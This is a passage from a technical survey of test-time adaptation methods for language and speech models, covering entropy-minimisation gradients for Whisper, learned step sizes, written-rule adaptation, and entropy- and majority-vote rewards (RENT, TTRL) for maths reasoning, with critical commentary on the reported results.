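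*Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) uses a similar vector for agents that operate websites. The agent trains the vector on the text of the current page at each step and resets it to zero for each new task. For example, if a travel site labels its button "Go", training on the page makes the model more likely to predict "Go" than the "Search" it would otherwise expect.

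### Learned step sizes for each layer

Xu and colleagues update LoRA corrections in every layer for each prompt, which allows much larger changes than SLOT's single vector. To control them, they train a small network, ScaleNet, to set the step sizes. It receives an average of the prompt's token features from the first and last layers and outputs a multiplier s for each layer ℓ and step k:

φ_ℓ^(k+1) = φ_ℓ^(k) + η s_ℓ^(k) ∇ log P(x).

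Here φ_ℓ stands for the LoRA parameters in layer ℓ, which correct two attention matrices, each with its own multiplier. During its own training, ScaleNet learns to choose multipliers that make the correct answer more likely after up to five steps on the prompt. It thus learns, from examples, when the condition on the joint probability holds.

The table gives perplexity per answer token on AdaptEval, converted from the reported log losses.

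| Model and step sizes | No adaptation | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B, fixed | 9.1 | 8.9 | 98,000 |
| Llama3.3-70B, learned per step | 9.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama3.3-70B, learned per layer and step | 9.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, fixed | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, learned per step | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, learned per layer and step | 8.9 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

Five steps on the prompt with a fixed step size destroyed the Llama model's ability to predict the answer but hardly affected Qwen. The learned multipliers were largest at the first step and often differed by orders of magnitude between neighbouring layers, which suggests that no single learning rate would suit the whole model.

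Lower perplexity did not always bring better scores for the generated text. After one step with multipliers for each layer, the Llama model had its lowest perplexity, but its ROUGE-Lsum fell from 0.233 to 0.224. After five steps, it was 0.273. Xu and colleagues point out that ROUGE-Lsum is highly sensitive to style, which models learn mainly from labelled examples.

The effect also depended on the type of prompt. On SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, five training steps raised ROUGE-Lsum from 0.708 to 0.735 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.772 to 0.831 for Qwen3-4B. On NQ-Open, which gives only a short factual question, the Qwen model improved from 0.132 to 0.171, but the Llama model fell from 0.277 to 0.251. A bare question contains little information about its answer, so the model can learn little from training on it.

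Adapting to the test prompt uses no labels, but training ScaleNet took about 30,000 labelled examples for each combination of model and dataset. An operator with that many examples could fine-tune the model on them instead, and Xu and colleagues do not compare ScaleNet with fine-tuning. ScaleNet may partly be learning what answers in a dataset usually look like.

### Written rules instead of weight updates

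All these methods require access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely grant. In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2026) freeze the weights and, to lower the entropy of the output, tune only a vector placed before the input, but computing the vector's gradient still requires that access. Zheng and colleagues' method, TF-TTCL, needs only the model's text output and an estimate of how probable each answer is. It stores what it learns as written rules and adds them to later prompts.

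For each question, it works as follows:

1. Retrieve up to 30 rules to follow and 30 mistakes to avoid, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the question.
2. Answer the question with these rules in the prompt.
3. Have the model reword the question in four ways and answer each version.
4. Divide the five answers into a better and a worse group. For mathematics, the most common answer defines the better group. For open questions, it consists of the answers most similar to the one from step 2.
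5. Take the answer with the lowest perplexity from each group, and have the model write one rule to follow and one mistake to avoid.

One GSM8K problem is to find how many slices of pizza Henry and three friends each get. From the answers, the model derived a rule to count everyone mentioned and a warning not to divide by the number of friends alone.

In the online test with Llama-3.1-8B, TF-TTCL reached an average ROUGE-Lsum of 0.219 across the four subjects, compared with 0.181 for TLM and 0.173 without adaptation. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 87.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, without any stored rules, raised accuracy from 82.5% to 85.8%, so the rest of the method added 1.7 points.

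The content of individual rules may not matter much. Rules drawn at random from the store gave 87.4% accuracy on GSM8K, almost the same as retrieved ones. In finance, random rules still gave about two thirds of the gain. Many of the rules may therefore work as general advice on how to answer. As with TLM, the metrics do not always improve together. In agriculture, TF-TTCL raised ROUGE-Lsum from 0.088 to 0.110, while BLEURT fell slightly.

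The method also works with larger models. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems with the method, compared with 20 without adaptation and 21 with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 89.2% to 95.5%.

TF-TTCL takes about twice as long to answer as a single call to the model (4.1 seconds against 2.05) if its calls run in parallel. Limiting the store to 1,000 rules did not reduce accuracy. An operator can read and delete a written rule much more easily than a change to the weights. But rules derived from one user's question also enter other users' prompts. Zheng and colleagues warn that the method may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input.

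## Entropy minimisation when the output is a sequence: speech recognition with Whisper

When Hu and colleagues ran Tent on language models, most scores fell sharply, but their loss covered only part of the entropy of a generated answer. The main test of the complete loss is in speech recognition, where a model writes a transcript token by token.

A classifier gives the probability of every label in a single pass, so its entropy is a short sum over the labels. For a transcript of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum would run over about 10⁹⁴ possible transcripts, which is too many to compute. The model also predicts each token from the audio and the tokens before it, so an update that changes the first token changes the later predictions too.

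### Speech models before Whisper

Early test-time adaptation for speech recognition used a model without this dependence. In *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*, Lin, Li and Lee (2022) used wav2vec 2.0, which cuts a recording into short frames and predicts a character or a blank for each. A fixed rule then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. Given the audio, the prediction for one frame does not depend on the characters chosen for other frames, so the entropy of the whole frame sequence is the sum of the frame entropies.

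SUTA adapts the model to one recording at a time. It minimises the average entropy of the model's predictions over the frames where a blank is not the most likely output, together with a loss that penalises confusion between pairs of characters. It updates the normalisation layers and the feature extractor for ten steps, transcribes the recording, and then restores the source model.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model adds many words. SUTA lowered it from 31.2% to 25.0% on CHiME-3, a set of noisy recordings, and from 24.4% to 16.7% on audiobook recordings with added random noise. Even without the added noise, it lowered the audiobook error rate from 8.6% to 7.3%.

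Most of the gain on CHiME-3 depended on an adjustment to the loss. A very confident frame has almost no entropy gradient, so the uncertain frames, which are less reliable, dominate the update. SUTA divides the logits by a temperature of 2.5 before computing the loss, which makes every prediction less confident and gives the confident frames more influence. Without this adjustment, the error rate fell only to 29.9%. Adaptation removed about 12% of the errors in recordings shorter than two seconds, compared with 17.5% in longer ones.

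Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SGEM*, extended the approach to models that condition each token on earlier ones. SGEM finds a likely transcript by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial transcripts at each step instead of only one. It then feeds this transcript back into the model, treats it as fixed and lowers the uncertainty at every position. Its measure of uncertainty is the Rényi entropy,

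H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ_k p_k^α.

This becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1, and the pseudo-label loss, −log of the highest probability, as α approaches infinity. Kim and colleagues set α to 1.25 or 1.5, so their loss lies between the two. They also added a term that lowers the probability of very unlikely tokens.

SGEM lowered wav2vec 2.0's average error rate over 12 test sets from 41.4% to 33.4%, and that of a Transducer, which does condition on earlier tokens, from 22.4% to 20.6%. SUTA did almost as well, with 34.1% and 20.8%. On recordings with noise from neighbours, however, SGEM raised the Transducer's error rate from 74.6% to 76.5%. It also raised wav2vec 2.0's from 91.6% to 106.7% when the model transcribed with beam search and an external language model. Both models already made so many errors on these recordings that there were few correct predictions to reinforce.

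### Estimating the entropy of a transcript

Models that generate each token from the ones before it are called autoregressive. In *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the complete gradient of the entropy for such models. Write π(y) for the probability of transcript y, given the recording. The quantity to minimise is

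H = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y).

The sum runs over all possible transcripts, so it has to be estimated from transcripts sampled from the model. There are two ways to do this:

- The sequence-level estimate adds up how improbable the sampled tokens were: Ĥ_seq(y) = −Σ_t log π(y_t | y_<t).
- The token-level estimate adds up the entropy of the model's whole prediction at each position: Ĥ_tok(y) = Σ_t H(π(· | y_<t)).

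Here y_<t denotes the tokens before position t. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their expected value is H. For the sequence-level estimate, this follows from the definition of entropy, because Ĥ_seq(y) is −log π(y). The token-level estimate replaces each sampled value −log π(y_t | y_<t) with its average over the possible next tokens given y_<t, which is the entropy of the prediction at that position. Replacing a value with its average leaves the overall mean unchanged.

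A transcript with only two tokens illustrates the difference. The first token is A with probability p and B otherwise. After A, the next token is certain, and after B, it is one of two equally likely tokens. The total entropy is H(p) + (1 − p) ln 2, where H(p) is the entropy of the first choice. With p = 0.4, the estimates are:

| First token drawn | Probability | Sequence-level estimate | Token-level estimate |
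|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.204 | 1.366 |
| Average | | 1.089 | 1.089 |

The token-level estimate often varies less between samples because it accounts for every possible next token, not just the one drawn. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared the same two kinds of estimate for the KL divergence between two versions of GPT-2. With one sample, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the token-level estimate and 0.16 for the sequence-level one.

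They also claim to prove that the token-level estimate never has the higher variance, but the table above is a counterexample. In it, A is the less likely first token but leads to a certain continuation. These two effects partly cancel in the sequence-level estimate but not in the token-level one. For outputs of a fixed length, the same comparison applies to the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which is a constant minus the entropy.

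Estimating the entropy takes only a few samples, but estimating its gradient is harder. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses token-level entropy estimates to look ahead while generating text, and two to four sampled continuations were enough for a stable value.

### The two parts of the gradient

The entropy is the average of Ĥ_tok(y), weighted by π(y), and both depend on the model's weights. Applying the product rule, and writing ∇π(y) as π(y)∇log π(y), gives

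∇H = E[∇Ĥ_tok(y)] + E[Ĥ_tok(y) ∇log π(y)],

where E is the average over sampled transcripts.

The first average, the token-entropy term, makes the predictions along each sampled transcript more confident but treats the transcript as fixed. The second average, the reweighting term, shifts probability from transcripts with high total entropy to those with low total entropy. It is the standard reinforcement learning formula with negative entropy as the reward.

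With the sequence-level estimate, the reweighting term is the whole gradient. The other term, the average of −∇log π(y), is zero because the probabilities of all transcripts always sum to 1. A program that only differentiates −log π(y) on the model's own samples therefore produces nothing but noise. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found similar errors in widely used training code for language models, which differentiates an estimate of the KL divergence as if the samples did not depend on the weights. In one of their small simulations, this made the divergence grow when it should have shrunk. They also point out that losses computed token by token leave out each token's effect on later ones.

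In the two-token example, the token-entropy term has slope ln((1 − p)/p) with respect to p, and the reweighting term has slope −ln 2. Gradient descent raises p when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. The even split after B does not change, because the slope there is zero.

| p | Token-entropy term | Reweighting term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
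| 0.4 | +0.41 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | +0.85 | −0.69 | +0.15 |

At p = 0.5, the token-entropy term does not change p, while the reweighting term and the full gradient both move the model towards A. At p = 0.4, B is the more likely first token, so the token-entropy term moves the model towards B. The full gradient moves it towards A, which is the first token of the most probable complete transcript. That transcript has a probability of 0.4, and the two that start with B have 0.3 each.

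At p = 0.3, each transcript that starts with B has a probability of 0.35, and the full gradient moves the model towards B. The reweighting term alone still moves it towards A, which raises the total entropy. Either term alone can therefore increase the entropy. As with a single label, a step towards A makes an error more likely if the speaker said B.

Huang and colleagues use this result to classify earlier methods. SGEM fixes a transcript and lowers the uncertainty of its tokens, so it keeps only the token-entropy term. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models to solve mathematical problems, also keeps only this term. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried several versions, including token-level reinforcement learning, which keeps only the reweighting term,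 and sequence-level reinforcement learning, which has the complete gradient.

### Adapting Whisper

Huang and colleagues tested the full gradient on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. An encoder turns the recording into features, and a decoder generates the transcript from them. Most of the experiments use the base version, which has 74 million parameters. Adaptation is episodic and works as follows for each recording:

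1. Generate 16 transcripts, either by random sampling or by beam search.
2. Estimate the entropy of each transcript and subtract the average for the other 15.
3. Take one gradient step on the normalisation layers of the encoder and decoder.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the model has taken ten gradient steps.
5. Transcribe the recording by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and restore the source model.

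The subtraction in step 2 makes the reweighting term less noisy. Suppose two transcripts are sampled, with entropies of 3 and 5. Without the subtraction, both have positive weights, so the term pushes down the probability of both. With it, their weights become −2 and +2, so the term pushes up the probability of the lower-entropy transcript and pushes down the other. The expected gradient stays the same, because the subtracted value comes from other samples and the average of ∇log π(y) is zero.

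Random sampling matches the derivation. Beam search biases the gradient because it returns the most probable transcripts it can find rather than a random sample. Huang and colleagues include beam search because better transcripts may provide a better training signal.

The experiments tested Whisper on audiobook recordings with ten kinds of noise, English spoken with six foreign accents, and audiobooks in seven other European languages. They used settings chosen on a separate dataset and kept the same throughout. The comparison method generates one greedy transcript per step and lowers its token entropies. The table gives average word error rates in percent.

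| Method | Noise | Accents | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.53 | 19.35 | 24.58 |
| Token-entropy term, greedy transcript | 21.91 | 18.77 | 24.08 |
| Full gradient, sequence-level | 21.34 | 17.68 | 24.17 |
| Full gradient, token-level | 20.77 | 17.05 | 24.07 |
| Full gradient, token-level, beam search | 19.15 | 16.21 | 22.63 |

With either estimate, the full gradient did not raise the error rate above that of the unadapted model on any of the 23 test sets. The greedy method raised it on one, Spanish-accented English, from 18.31% to 19.47%. On that set, the full gradient lowered the error rate to 17.57% with random sampling and the token-level estimate, and to 15.19% with beam search.

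The gains in other languages were small. The full gradient with random sampling was no better on average than the greedy method, and worse on German (19.51% against 19.14%) and Portuguese (23.74% against 23.13%). In Dutch, the error rate fell only from 30.88% to 30.58%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the distribution shift is smaller in these languages.

The sequence-level and token-level versions have the same expected gradient, so the difference between them probably comes from how noisy the estimates are. Huang and colleagues think the token-level version helps because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, and because recognition errors often affect single tokens.

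The relative gain did not shrink in larger models. Under random noise, adaptation with beam search lowered the error rate from 37.4% to 33.21% for Whisper tiny and from 8.54% to 7.56% for Whisper large, a relative reduction of about 11% in each case. For the base model, the error rate under this noise kept falling up to 20 steps, the most that Huang and colleagues tried.

#### Full and partial gradients

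The greedy method differs from the full gradient in its loss and in the number of transcripts it uses. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues compared the full gradient with each of its two terms on random noise, Spanish accents and Polish, using 1 to 64 random samples.

With several samples, the full gradient and the reweighting term alone both did better than the token-entropy term alone, and the full gradient was usually best. More samples hardly changed the results for the token-entropy term. With only one sample, there is nothing to subtract, so the reweighting term becomes unstable and the token-entropy term alone works better. The full gradient is therefore useful only if the system has enough compute to generate several transcripts per step.

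#### How much beam search contributes

Beam search can also improve transcripts without adaptation. Huang and colleagues compared it with adaptation on six randomly chosen test sets. The table gives word error rates in percent. Both adapted models use the full token-level gradient.

| Test set | Greedy decoding | Beam search, no adaptation | Adapted on random samples | Adapted on beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
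| Random noise | 27.37 | 24.72 | 24.95 | 23.16 |
| Typing noise | 17.77 | 16.17 | 16.10 | 14.86 |
| Korean accent | 14.56 | 13.50 | 12.45 | 11.86 |
| Spanish accent | 18.31 | 17.03 | 17.57 | 15.19 |
| Italian | 32.86 | 31.83 | 31.92 | 30.59 |
| Polish | 25.31 | 22.08 | 24.84 | 23.20 |

Beam search without adaptation did better than adaptation on random samples in four of the six sets, and it was the best method on Polish. On the other five sets, it achieved 39% to 63% of the improvement from adapting on beam search transcripts. Beam search alone is therefore worth trying first. The adapted models all used greedy decoding, so these results do not show whether beam search would improve their final transcripts further.

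#### Cost

With ten steps of 16 transcripts each, Whisper generates 160 transcripts before the final one. Adapting on beam-search transcripts took nearly 35% less time than adapting on random samples, which are sometimes much longer. Huang and colleagues still consider their method too slow for real-time use, and it needs more memory than the greedy method. SUTA, which generates no transcripts during adaptation, took only 0.115 seconds per second of audio on the same type of graphics processor.

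### Confident mistakes

*Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (Fang, Xie and Liu, 2026) adapted Whisper at test time two months before the study by Huang and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first to do so. Fang and colleagues' method, ASR-TRA, generates four varied transcripts besides the original, and a separate model, CLAP, scores how well each matches the audio. A reinforcement learning step then makes the better-scoring transcripts more likely. This step has the same form as the reweighting term but uses the CLAP score instead of entropy.

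On the tiny version of Whisper, ASR-TRA lowered the average error rate over eight kinds of noise from 32.71% to 28.64%, compared with 30.22% for SGEM and 32.27% for SUTA. SUTA increased the error rate for three of the eight kinds, including copying machine noise, where it rose from 39.40% to 43.52%.

Fang and colleagues also selected the 100 recordings with random noise on which Whisper was most confident. Its error rate on them was 83.61%, far above the 45.06% for all recordings with this noise, so high confidence was a sign of error here. SUTA raised the error rate on these 100 recordings to 122.37%, while SGEM lowered it to 63.00% and ASR-TRA to 45.17%. The CLAP score is only a rough guide to the error rate (rank correlation −0.43), but it does not depend on Whisper's confidence.

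Repetition could explain part of this pattern. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a word, which adds many extra words that are each easy to predict. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the unadapted model transcribed "a quarter past 10 half past" as a list of numbers followed by a long string of fives, and their method corrected it. The reweighting term may help here because it compares the total entropy of whole transcripts, and uncertainty can add up over more tokens in a long transcript. This effect disappears if the model is almost certain of every repeated token. Huang and colleagues report no separate results for recordings on which Whisper was confident but wrong.

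### Earlier failures on generated text

Hu and colleagues argued that entropy minimisation ignores the dependence between tokens and can therefore harm language models. Xu and colleagues also cite the view that entropy is poorly suited to text generation. However, Hu and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, tested versions of Tent that use only the token-entropy term, so their results do not show what the complete gradient would do.

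The missing term probably does not explain all of the damage, because the token-entropy term alone lowered Whisper's average error rate in all three groups of test sets. It also helped Phi-4-Multimodal, a larger model with 5.6 billion parameters that follows written instructions about a recording. In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted this model to recordings with background noise. The table gives their best results with the token-entropy loss.

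| Task | No adaptation | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 5.83% | 4.99% |
| Translation into English, BLEU | 25.33 | 26.98 |
| Translation from English, BLEU | 31.41 | 33.38 |
| Questions about audio, accuracy | 36.11% | 36.80% |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and higher is better. For transcription, using only tokens with a probability of at least 80% gave the best result. Without this filter, the error rate fell to 5.23% after three steps but rose to 5.49% after five. For the other tasks, using all tokens worked best. The gains were larger with echoes added to the noise, where the error rate for transcription fell by 6.4 percentage points from 32.7%.

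Wu and colleagues restored the model after every batch of five recordings and took at most five steps, whereas Hu and colleagues let updates accumulate over thousands of questions. This difference may matter as much as the missing term. Even with the full gradient, the model could still collapse on a long stream, because a constant, certain answer minimises entropy.

Entropy minimisation also suits speech recognition because a recording usually has one correct transcript, whereas a question often has many good answers. Total entropy tends to grow with length, so the full gradient could favour short answers over complete ones. Long answers also make the reweighting term noisier, because a single score for the whole answer adjusts the probability of every token.

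Agarwal and colleagues applied the full sequence-level gradient to text, but to train models for reasoning rather than to adapt them to a distribution shift. A direct test would be to run the full gradient on the questions that Hu and colleagues used, once with a reset after each question and once without. If the version with resets worked and the other collapsed, the main problem would be accumulated updates. If both worked, the earlier failures would be due mostly to the missing term.

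## Confidence and majority votes as training signals for reasoning

A mathematics question, like a speech recording, usually has one correct answer, but a model can reach it through many chains of reasoning. Two methods from 2025 therefore train on whole sampled answers, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then makes answers with above-average rewards for that question more likely and the rest less likely. Ordinary reasoning training uses labels to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These two methods have no labels, so they must derive the reward from the model's own answers.

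### Rewarding low entropy

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward confident predictions. Their method, RENT, gives an answer y with T tokens the reward

R(y) = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t),

where p_t is the model's prediction for token t. This has the form of the reweighting term in the Whisper experiments, except that it averages the entropy over tokens instead of adding it up. Averaging removes the advantage of short answers but leaves a loophole. Adding 100 almost certain tokens to an answer of 100 tokens halves its average entropy without improving the answer.

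The experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The test sets were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, AIME 2024 and AMC, which has 83 problems from an easier US school competition. Only GSM8K had separate training questions. On the other four, RENT trained the models on the test questions without the answers.

A model can lose points on these tests by putting a correct answer in the wrong format. To measure this effect, Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model with a reward of 1 for answers in the requested format and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

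| Test set | No training | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| MATH-500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The format reward alone produced around 40% of the entropy reward's gain on the three harder mathematics sets and two thirds of it on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so the initial average of 23.5% is below random guessing, which suggests the models often failed to give a valid answer. On GSM8K, most of the average gain came from Mistral 7B, which improved by 11 points. The other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points, although most had little room to improve.

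Prabhudesai and colleagues say the two mathematics models gained so much because they initially followed instructions poorly and so scored at or near zero. Their own results don't fit this explanation, because these models start at 74.4% and 83.4% on MATH-500.

Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B's answers at random raised its average over the five sets from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same gain as the format reward produced. The entropy reward raised the average to 57.7%, so about a third of its gain did not depend on measuring confidence.

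Agarwal and colleagues also used negative entropy as a reward, but trained on questions separate from the tests. Their version of Qwen 7B matched or beat models trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. Another variant leaves the weights unchanged and instead adjusts the logits before choosing each token, which lowers the entropy of the prediction. Like any entropy step on a single prediction, this doesn't change which token is most likely. It only makes the model less likely to sample an improbable one, much like a lower sampling temperature. With this variant, Qwen 32B matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, using about a third of the compute needed to sample many answers and vote.

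### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the most common answer as a pseudo-label. For each question, their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. Sample 64 answers from the model.
2. Extract the final result from each and find the most common one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer with that result and 0 to the others.
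4. Take a GRPO step on 32 of the 64 answers.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces a new majority each time.

This is offline adaptation. The model trains on MATH-500 for 10 passes, AMC for 30 and AIME 2024 for 80, and is then scored on the same questions. On MATH-500, that means sampling 320,000 answers. The table gives the accuracy of single answers in percent, before and after training.

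| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

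Training a model on its own majority votes can make its single answers more accurate than the original votes. On AMC, the smallest model's single answers ended more than 20 points above its original votes. This is possible because training on one question can improve answers to others, and the votes get better as the model does. On MATH-500, training with majority votes worked almost as well as training with the true answers.

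When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, it averaged 55.9% with the majority reward and 57.7% with the entropy reward. The difference comes entirely from AIME, where the model trained with the entropy reward solved about three more of the 30 problems.

### How much of the gain is better reasoning

TTRL's gains are largest for base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems were the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. It probably often kept writing after it had solved the problem, or reached the limit. TTRL shortened these answers to an average of 624 tokens and raised accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2%. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose less, from 22.3%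 to 39.2%.

Instruction tuning achieves about the same improvement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested the instruction-tuned version of this model. It scored 73.2% on MATH-500 without adaptation, almost the same as the base version after TTRL, and TTRL raised it by a further 4.7 points. This suggests that an operator who starts with an instruction-tuned model should expect gains of around five points on such problems, rather than 40. The base model's gain may not have come entirely from format, because instruction tuning can improve reasoning as well.

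*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the gains transfer by running TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with one test set and scoring the model on all three.

| Questions used for training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 65.5 |
| AMC | 11.5 | 48.9 | 66.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 73.0 |

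Training on the 30 AIME problems produced 81% of the gain on MATH-500 that training on MATH-500 itself produced, so the model does more than memorise its majority answers. A developer could therefore obtain most of this gain before the model is used, by training on other unlabelled problems. On AIME, training on other problems produced less than half of the gain that training on AIME itself produced.

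### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a question has a probability of 0.45, the most likely wrong answer 0.35 and four other wrong answers 0.05 each. The table gives the approximate chance that the vote picks the correct answer, both with these probabilities and with the top two swapped. Ties count as half.

| Answers sampled | Correct 0.45, wrong 0.35 | Correct 0.35, wrong 0.45 |
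|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67% | 33% |
| 64 | 82% | 18% |
| 256 | 96% | 4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A majority vote over many samples almost surely returns the model's most probable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. With the 64 samples that TTRL uses, chance still has some influence on the result.

If the vote picks answer m, a gradient step of size 1 on the expected reward raises the logit of m by p_m(1 − p_m) and lowers the logit of every other answer j by p_j p_m. Suppose a wrong answer with probability 0.45 wins the vote. The step raises its probability to 0.54 and lowers the correct answer's from 0.35 to 0.28. The correct answer's chance of winning the next 64-sample vote then falls from 18% to less than 1%. Real training steps are much smaller, but there are many of them, and each vote the wrong answer wins makes it more likely to win the next.

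On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers varied widely, so most of them did not match the wrong majority answer and rightly got a reward of 0. They see this as one reason TTRL works even on difficult problems. But when the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and GRPO makes any correct answer in the group less likely. The model's final accuracy of 40.2% is close to the initial 37%, so most of its gain could come from questions where the majority was already right.

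### Bias and sampling noise in the vote

Wang and colleagues separate two causes of a wrong vote. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. The vote has a bias if ρ is below ½, because the model's more common answer is then wrong. Sampling noise is the probability V that a vote of m samples disagrees with the more common answer. The probability of a wrong vote is V without bias and 1 − V with it, and

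V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

With ρ = 0.6 and 64 samples, the bound is 28%, while the actual probability is about 5%. More samples bring V towards zero, so the vote approaches the model's more common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Detecting a bias requires outside information, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer produces the same unanimous votes as one that is always right, however many samples are drawn.

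With more than two answers, the most common one can be correct even if ρ is below ½, as in the example with 0.45 and 0.35. The formulas don't cover this case, but the distinction between bias and noise still applies.

Wang and colleagues try to limit the damage from noise. Their method trains on pairs of answers, one that agrees with the vote and one that doesn't. It gives more weight to pairs in which the current model already ranks the agreeing answer higher. The weighting depends more on this ranking when the vote is close, which tends to make updates on contested questions smaller. The method also saves the answers to a question once all 32 samples agree. If a later vote has a different result, the model trains on the saved answers instead, which can preserve either a correct answer or an incorrect one.

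The comparison covers five instruction-tuned models and six test sets of mathematics and science questions. Each model was trained on the test questions and scored at the end of a fixed training period. The table shows how many of the 30 combinations of model and test set scored above the source model, scored below it, or collapsed.

| Method | Above | Below | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy reward (RENT) | 7 | 12 | 11 |
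| Majority reward (TTRL) | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Their method scored higher than every other adaptation method in 18 combinations and tied for the best score in four. The 24 successes they report also include two combinations in which every method collapsed. The average advantage over TTRL was only one point on MATH-500. It was largest on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where TTRL lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 39.5% to 10.9% and the new method raised it to 45.3%.

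The entropy reward had improved all 30 combinations of model and test set in the original experiments, so seven out of 30 is a striking difference. Long training probably explains part of it. Wang and colleagues trained for 40 to 240 passes through the questions and did not select the best intermediate version, which an operator could not do either without labels.

TTRL collapsed in one run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025. Agreement among the model's answers rose towards 100% while almost all the majority answers stayed wrong, and accuracy eventually reached zero. As with the collapsed classifiers, the problem was not visible in the training loss.

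### How correct minority answers disappear

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL training. They call a problem "degraded" if the model's accuracy on it starts at 50% or higher and later falls by more than 20 points, and "learned" if accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%.

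On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B degraded on 13.8% of problems and learned 0.6%, compared with 0.8% and 0.4% for the newer Qwen3-4B and 53.8% and 0.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. Among the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at first and almost none in the last third of training. The share of correct samples fell from 41.1% while the majority answer was still changing often to 3.3% once it had settled.

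The Llama figures probably overstate the damage. Lin and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but the shares of problems they class as degraded or unsolved would leave at most about a third of its answers correct. Their strict definition of "learned" also excludes problems that the model originally solved one time in five and later solved reliably.

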